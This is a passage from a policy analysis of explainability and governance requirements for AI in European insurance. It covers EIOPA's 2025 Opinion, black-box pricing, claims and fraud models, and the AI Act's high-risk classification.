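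An insurer with ordinary motor data would therefore struggle to show that it needs a black box. It might have a better case with richer data. The Belgian data contains only about a dozen possible rating factors, and Henckaerts and colleagues suspected that boosted trees would be more profitable with more factors. Even then, the insurer should compare its black box with the best explainable model it can build, since beating an old GLM would be weak evidence that it needs a black box.

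### Whether other safeguards can replace an explanation

An insurer that needs a black-box model still has to make up for the missing explanation. The group suggested closer human oversight and better data management, but said a human reviewer may not be enough if the system learned from biased data. Its example was a fraud model that leads loss adjusters, who investigate claims, to scrutinise some ethnic groups more closely.

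This can happen even if the adjusters make no mistakes. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 2% are fraudulent in both. The model flags 300 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, and is no better than chance at picking out the fraudulent ones. The adjusters investigate every flagged claim correctly and find six frauds in the first group and two in the second. The insurer's records now contain three times as much detected fraud for the first group, and a model trained on them may well keep flagging more of its claims. An auditor could discover the problem by comparing the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent. It was 2% in both groups, so the extra scrutiny of the first was unjustified.

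The group wanted insurers to manage their data carefully and run statistical tests for discrimination. Such tests can reveal bias even in a black-box model, but they don't explain to a claimant why their claim was rejected.

Redress is a weaker substitute for explanation because, as the group itself argued, people struggle to challenge decisions they do not understand. EIOPA considers that insurers' existing complaints procedures would normally suffice, but a complaint about a black-box model's decision will help only if somebody reconsiders the case independently and gives reasons, much as Commain proposed. These safeguards can therefore protect customers as a group quite well while leaving an individual customer without an explanation.

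### What EIOPA changed in 2025

EIOPA narrowed the exception for black boxes in its 2025 Opinion. Paragraph 3.6 lets insurers compensate for a lack of explainability with measures such as data governance or human oversight. This applies to systems, such as those that process images, videos or text, whose outputs nobody can comprehensively explain and that have no suitable alternatives. Under paragraph 3.27, which repeats the condition about alternatives, insurers should add stronger guardrails and more human oversight where necessary. They should also test high-impact uses comprehensively before and after release.

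Neither paragraph mentions economic benefits, so an insurer can no longer use profit alone to justify a black box it cannot explain. Much now depends on the word "suitable", which EIOPA did not define. An insurer might call a GLM unsuitable because its loss is 1% higher. A supervisor could reasonably ask in reply whether the insurer had tried an explainable boosting machine.

Paragraph 3.26 is more permissive, listing explainable algorithms, challengers and tools such as SHAP and LIME as possible approaches without ranking them. It also accepts statistical explanations when the insurer justifies and documents them. EIOPA did not repeat the group's view that insurers should accept worse performance in high-impact uses if explainability requires it. An insurer that persuades its supervisor that SHAP provides a meaningful explanation may never need the exception.

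EIOPA told insurers to document and address the assumptions and limitations of these tools, which is firmer than the group's request to document them "to the extent possible". But it left out the specific weaknesses the group had named. In a footnote, it says that SHAP and LIME both focus on local explanations, whereas supervisors should receive a global one. Global tools also have problems. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows a factor's average effect across all customers. As Henckaerts and colleagues point out, a factor that raises the prediction for half the customers and lowers it for the rest can produce a flat line, which wrongly suggests that the factor has no effect.

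An insurer that chooses a simple GLM may fall outside the Opinion's scope. EIOPA uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system and cites European Commission guidelines that exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression. EIOPA adds that insurance law requires adequate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

### Generative AI

The insurance industry's main worry about strict explainability concerned large language models. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, argued in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) that it is often impossible to explain in simple terms why such a model made a particular choice. A strict requirement could therefore make it harder for insurers to use generative AI. The federation also warned that some kinds of explanation could reduce accuracy or create privacy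 and security problems. It suggested that different people need different kinds of explanation. An auditor might want to know about a system's safety and performance, while someone whose claim was refused might want to know whether the decision was fair.

Whether the objection is convincing depends on what insurers use these models for. EIOPA (2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, although most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Another 23% plan to adopt it within three years, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, drafting emails and contracts, and assisting programmers and underwriters. The rest, such as chatbots, were for customers. Insurers named hallucinations (inaccurate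 outputs) as the top risk, and they relied heavily on outside suppliers.

The objection is strong for data extraction. If a model reads a repair bill as €1,840 and the bill says €1,480, a claims handler can correct the mistake without knowing why the model made it. The objection is much weaker for an underwriting assistant that recommends refusing an applicant, because no document gives the right answer. The model may generate a fluent explanation for its recommendation, but that explanation need not reflect how the model produced it.

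Even data extraction can affect a customer's price. If a language model misreads the date of an illness in a medical report and nobody checks the output, the insurer may enter the wrong date into a fully explainable pricing model. The insurer could then explain exactly how the date affected the premium without noticing that the date was wrong.

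## Underwriting, claims handling and fraud detection

Some uses of AI need much more explanation than others. EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics wanted every insurer to begin with an impact assessment, rating the severity and likelihood of the harm a system could cause.

### The impact assessment

The insurer rates severity and likelihood as low, medium or high, and combines them as follows.

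| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Medium | High | High |
| **Medium likelihood** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low likelihood** | Low | Low | Medium |

Severity includes harm to consumers and to the insurer. For consumers, it depends on how many people the system affects, what they could lose, whether they are vulnerable, whether the system might discriminate, and whether the type of insurance is essential. For the insurer, it depends on the threat to its operations, finances, legal position and reputation. The insurer judges likelihood from features that make failure more probable, such as scoring people, automating decisions, using complex or novel technology, and buying data or models from outside, and does not have to measure an error rate. The insurer also chooses how to weight each indicator, so two insurers could rate the same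 system differently, and each has an incentive to rate its own system low. The group's main protection against this was to have insurers document the assessment.

Suppose a life insurer uses a model that automatically refuses applicants. A refusal can leave a family without protection, and many of the people refused will have been ill. The group specifically wanted insurers to consider people whom they reject or quote an unaffordable premium. Severity is therefore high. Likelihood is also high, because the model scores people, uses health data and makes serious decisions with no human involved.

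Suppose an insurer uses software to read invoices for claims under €200, and the software misreads 2% of 50,000 invoices a year by an average of €30. This affects 1,000 customers, perhaps more than the life insurer refuses, but severity is low because the errors total only €30,000 and a customer can spot one by comparing the payment with the bill. Even if the insurer rates the likelihood as high because the software is new and opaque, the overall impact is only medium.

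Other things being equal, a higher impact calls for more explanation. But the group said that a high-impact use does not always need a high level of explainability, because measures such as human oversight can sometimes reduce the harm instead. This seems right where somebody can check the output before it hurts anyone. A loss adjuster who inspects a damaged car can correct a bad repair estimate without knowing how the model produced it. But an underwriter cannot check a prediction that an applicant will die early, because nobody will know for years whether it was right. The group wanted insurers to assess whether their chosen safeguards are sufficient in combination. It gave sales recommendations as an example of a use that needs little explanation, because customers can decline the product, although insurers must still control the data they use and comply with the rules on selling insurance.

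EIOPA kept this approach in its 2025 Opinion, with similar criteria. In *EIOPA Consultation*, its response to the draft, the Actuarial Association of Europe asked what governance should be proportionate to. A small insurer might use AI to handle claims in a way that seriously affects its customers' lives, and a test based on the insurer's size would require too little governance. In paragraph 3.2 of the final text, EIOPA tied the assessment to the system's potential impact on customers and on the insurer, so an insurer's small size should do little to reduce the governance required.

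### Underwriting and pricing

The group thought pricing and underwriting needed a high level of explainability for customers, who are owed reasons, and supervisors, who check the tariff. In some cases, the group would let an insurer satisfy supervisors by continuously monitoring its aggregate results. Such monitoring can protect the insurer's solvency, but it is weak evidence that individual prices are right. If a tariff overcharges half of its customers by €50 and undercharges the other half by €50, the errors cancel out in the aggregate results.

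Insurers normally use generalized linear models (GLMs) for their tariffs, partly because GLMs are easy to explain and make "what if" questions simple to answer. If an actuary cuts the multiplier for young drivers from 1.5 to 1.4 in a GLM without interactions, every young driver's premium falls by 6.7%. In a neural network, a similar change may affect each driver's premium differently.

Human oversight is a worse substitute for explanation in pricing than in claims handling. The group pointed out that customers with similar risks should pay similar prices, so it may be unfair for an employee to change one customer's premium. It preferred that staff set limits on the model's outputs beforehand, look for hidden discrimination and monitor the results, but these measures do not explain to a customer why she pays a particular premium.

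A telematics device in the car records how the customer drives, and the insurer turns the recordings into a score. In its chapter on fairness, the group wrote favourably about such data because speeding might distinguish careful young drivers from reckless ones, which age does not. In the transparency chapter, it conceded that insurers will probably need black-box models for data such as how often the emergency brakes activate, and that they can explain only roughly how those models use the data. A rating factor can therefore have a better causal link to accidents than age does and still be much harder to explain.

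Suppose a driver's premium is €600 before her driving score is applied, and a score of 62 out of 100 adds 10%. The insurer can tell her exactly how much the score cost her, €60, and that a score of 80 would have added nothing. But this doesn't help her reach 80. A neural network calculated her score from months of journeys, and she may not know whether her speed, her night shifts or the traffic on her route to work lowered it.

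The group still wanted customers to know when a driving score is among the main factors in their premium. For the part that insurers cannot explain, it wanted other safeguards, chosen partly by how much the opaque data affects the premium. An insurer could, for example, limit the score's effect to 5%, so that this driver would pay at most €30 more because of a score nobody can fully explain to her. The disadvantage is that very good drivers would also save at most €30.

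Insurers can also use telematics data to coach drivers on their speed, acceleration or choice of route. An insurer that can advise a customer to brake more gently should be able to tell her roughly how her braking affected her score. Otherwise, the advice may have little to do with how the insurer sets her price.

### Claims handling

The group accepted black-box systems for reading documents and analysing photographs because it saw no practical alternative and the benefits seemed to exceed the risks. Insurers may not need much human oversight for small claims or internal paperwork, but they should have more for larger claims and while the technology is new to them. Sensitive images, such as faces or human organs, need additional safeguards.

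Before a customer submits a claim, the additional information that the group suggested giving her could include:

- what the system can and cannot do
- whether an employee is involved or the settlement offer is fully automated
- what the photographs must look like, including their size, colour and angle
- whether she must send photographs or can ask a human expert to examine the car
- whether the insurer combines the image with personal or behavioural data to set the payment, and whether she agrees to this.

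The group also suggested human review when a claim exceeds a set amount, the customer is vulnerable, fraud is suspected, or the car will be off the road long enough to cause serious disruption. The last condition is sensible, since someone waiting for a €700 repair could lose her job if she cannot get to work.

Suppose a driver scrapes a wall and damages a door and bumper. The insurer tells her in its app which photographs to send. It also tells her that a model will calculate the offer, that the model cannot detect damage behind the bumper, and that she can ask for an inspection instead. She sends the photographs, and the model estimates the repair at €1,150. The insurer reviews claims above €2,000, but hers is lower, the car still drives and nothing else triggers a review, so she receives an automatic offer for the estimated amount. Her garage then finds a broken sensor behind the bumper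 and quotes €2,300.

An employee would have reviewed a €2,300 claim, but nobody reviewed this one because the insurer compared its threshold with the model's own estimate. Customers most need a review when that estimate is too low, and a low estimate is also what prevents the review. The insurer could also compare the threshold with the garage's quote, or review every offer that a customer disputes. The group did recommend an appeals process that involves people.

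To appeal effectively, the driver needs to know why the offer was €1,150. But the claims guidance in chapter VII, on transparency, mostly covers what to tell customers beforehand and leaves out how to explain a refused or reduced claim. The group's table of information for different recipients covers only pricing and underwriting. Insurers would have to rely on the general principle that explanations should be meaningful. This omission is serious because the group itself listed the refusal of legitimate claims, inaccurate repair estimates and unfair settlements among the harms AI could cause.

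The omission is also easier to fix than the problem with telematics. The insurer could tell the driver that it allowed €450 for the door, €700 for the bumper and nothing for the sensor, which was not visible. She could then send a photograph of the sensor, even though nobody can explain how the neural network recognised the dent. If the insurer refuses a claim, it can name the policy term it relied on and the facts that it thinks make the term apply. Claims decisions have to follow the contract, so a legitimate refusal should have a reason that does not depend on the model.

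The group's suggestion about behavioural data is harder to defend if customers can agree to any use of it. Suppose two drivers have identical damage worth €1,150, and the insurer offers one €950 because a model predicts she will accept it. Elsewhere in the report, the group wrote that insurers should not be allowed to use behavioural data to estimate a customer's "willingness to accept" a compensation offer, and ticking a box in an app should not change that. The disclosure makes more sense for data that bears on the loss, such as a telematics record of the collision.

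The group also proposed measuring how well claims models work by how often customers escalate their cases. A low rate might mean that the offers are fair, or that customers accept an offer of €1,150 because they don't know what it leaves out.

EIOPA included neither the list of disclosures nor the triggers in its Opinion, so a claimant depends on the general right to ask how AI influenced the decision. The Actuarial Association of Europe had warned that the draft could make image processing sound inherently low-risk, although it can have significant effects in claims handling. Paragraph 3.6 of the final Opinion still gives image processing as an example, but the exception there rests on the lack of suitable alternatives, so a supervisor should not read it as a judgement that the harm is small. The Association also noted that technical methods exist for interpreting the output of image models.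 It wanted a clearer definition of "comprehensively explain", but EIOPA kept the expression without defining it.

### Fraud detection

A fraud model scores claims so that staff can decide which ones to investigate first. The group wanted a human to look into the case before the score directly affects a customer. No model should by itself label anyone a fraudster, either when they apply for insurance or when they claim, because fraud is a crime in most countries and the insurer has to prove it.

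A flag from even a good fraud detection model would be poor proof of fraud. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 180 of them along with 5% of the honest claims. It would then flag 490 honest claims, which is 73% of the 670 claims flagged in total.

The group was inconsistent about how explainable a fraud score should be. In the transparency chapter, it wrote that explainability "may be low" if the insurer has other safeguards, although investigators would work better with a score they understood. In the fairness chapter, it required the model to give an investigator enough information to understand why it flagged a claim. The stricter version is better, because an investigator who sees only a score of 87 may go looking for anything suspicious. If she knows that the model flagged the claim because the policy was less than two weeks old, she can check whether a hailstorm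 hit the whole town that week and close the case.

The group would let insurers withhold details of their fraud systems from customers, but supervisors can have full access. Insurers have a good reason to keep the detection rules secret, because a fraudster who knew about the two-week rule would claim in the third week. This is a much weaker reason to hide the evidence against a particular person. If an insurer rejects a claim because the photograph appears to predate the policy, an honest customer may be able to show that her camera had the wrong date, but only if she knows that the date is the problem. The insurer will have to produce its evidence anyway if it wants to prove fraud.

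A customer whom the insurer investigates for months but never accuses is in a more difficult position. The group acknowledged that an unjustified investigation is slow and distressing, especially after an accident or a serious loss, so the score can harm her before anyone has proved fraud. Some models analyse networks of people and may flag her because of her relatives or friends. She cannot correct a supposed connection she has never heard of. The insurer could at least tell her that it is investigating, which documents would help and where to complain. The group called for effective redress but did not explain how someone could contest a suspicion without knowing the grounds for it. A supervisor with full access can discover that a model flags too many honest people, but this will not get her claim paid.

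In 2025, EIOPA did not repeat the exception for fraud detection. An insurer that wants to withhold details would probably rely on paragraph 3.27, which allows it to adapt explanations to how the AI is used.

### The AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so a use can have a high impact in the group's sense without being high-risk in law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define risk assessment, within the high-risk category for life and health insurance, as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or withdraw cover, or to set its terms. Automated refusal of life cover clearly qualifies. The category also includes accident and sickness insurance, private long-term care insurance and life cover that pays off a loan.

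Motor and home insurance fall outside the high-risk category. So does claims management, even in health insurance, although the Commission accepted that the outcome might affect what customers get from their policies. A life or health pricing system stays in the category even if it can also detect fraud, but a separate fraud detection system is outside it. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. For uses outside the category, insurers mainly have to follow existing insurance law, as interpreted in the 2025 Opinion, along with data protection law and a few general duties under the AI Act.

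The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Systems already in use by December 2027 will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private insurer could therefore introduce an opaque life underwriting model in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules by not changing its design significantly. The Opinion excludes high-risk systems, so supervisors might have only the underlying insurance law to rely on. Insurers regularly refit their models, and it is debatable whether new data alone would count as a significant design change.

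The Actuarial Association of Europe doubted that the AI Act's high-risk category captures all the serious cases. In its consultation response, it pointed out that settling non-life claims can have "life-altering financial consequences", and asked for guidance on whether such uses need stronger governance. A family whose house has burned down may depend on a payment of €300,000, but the high-risk rules will not cover the model that calculates it, although they will cover the pricing of a small life policy. EIOPA could not extend the AI Act, but it acknowledged that the remaining systems carry different levels of risk, so a supervisor can expect more of an insurer that uses AI to settle the house claim than of one that uses it to process a €200 invoice. The Association also asked whether insurers must achieve explainability or only make reasonable efforts, and suggested restricting unexplainable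 models in high-impact uses. EIOPA wrote that insurers "should ensure" meaningful explanations, which sounds like a required result, but its exception for systems without suitable alternatives weakens this.

The Association was also concerned about whether GLMs count as AI, and it asked EIOPA to confirm that traditional GLMs do not. If they do not, a life insurer could use one to refuse applicants without coming under the high-risk rules. EIOPA replied in paragraph 2.10 by citing the guidelines on linear and logistic regression and pointing out that insurance law covers mathematical models whether or not they count as AI, but it did not mention GLMs by name. The Association repeated its request in the *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), and the question was still open the following summer. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk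 AI Systems*, summarised the Association's request that the Commission exclude GLMs, mortality tables and other transparent actuarial methods.

EIOPA's answer is adequate for motor insurance, where the insurer needs sound governance whatever its model is called. The definition of AI matters more in life insurance, where the high-risk rules depend on it. The Association also wants classification to depend on a system's autonomy and human oversight rather than its statistical complexity. This is hard to reconcile with exempting GLMs by name, because a GLM that automatically refuses applicants has more autonomy than a neural network that advises an underwriter.
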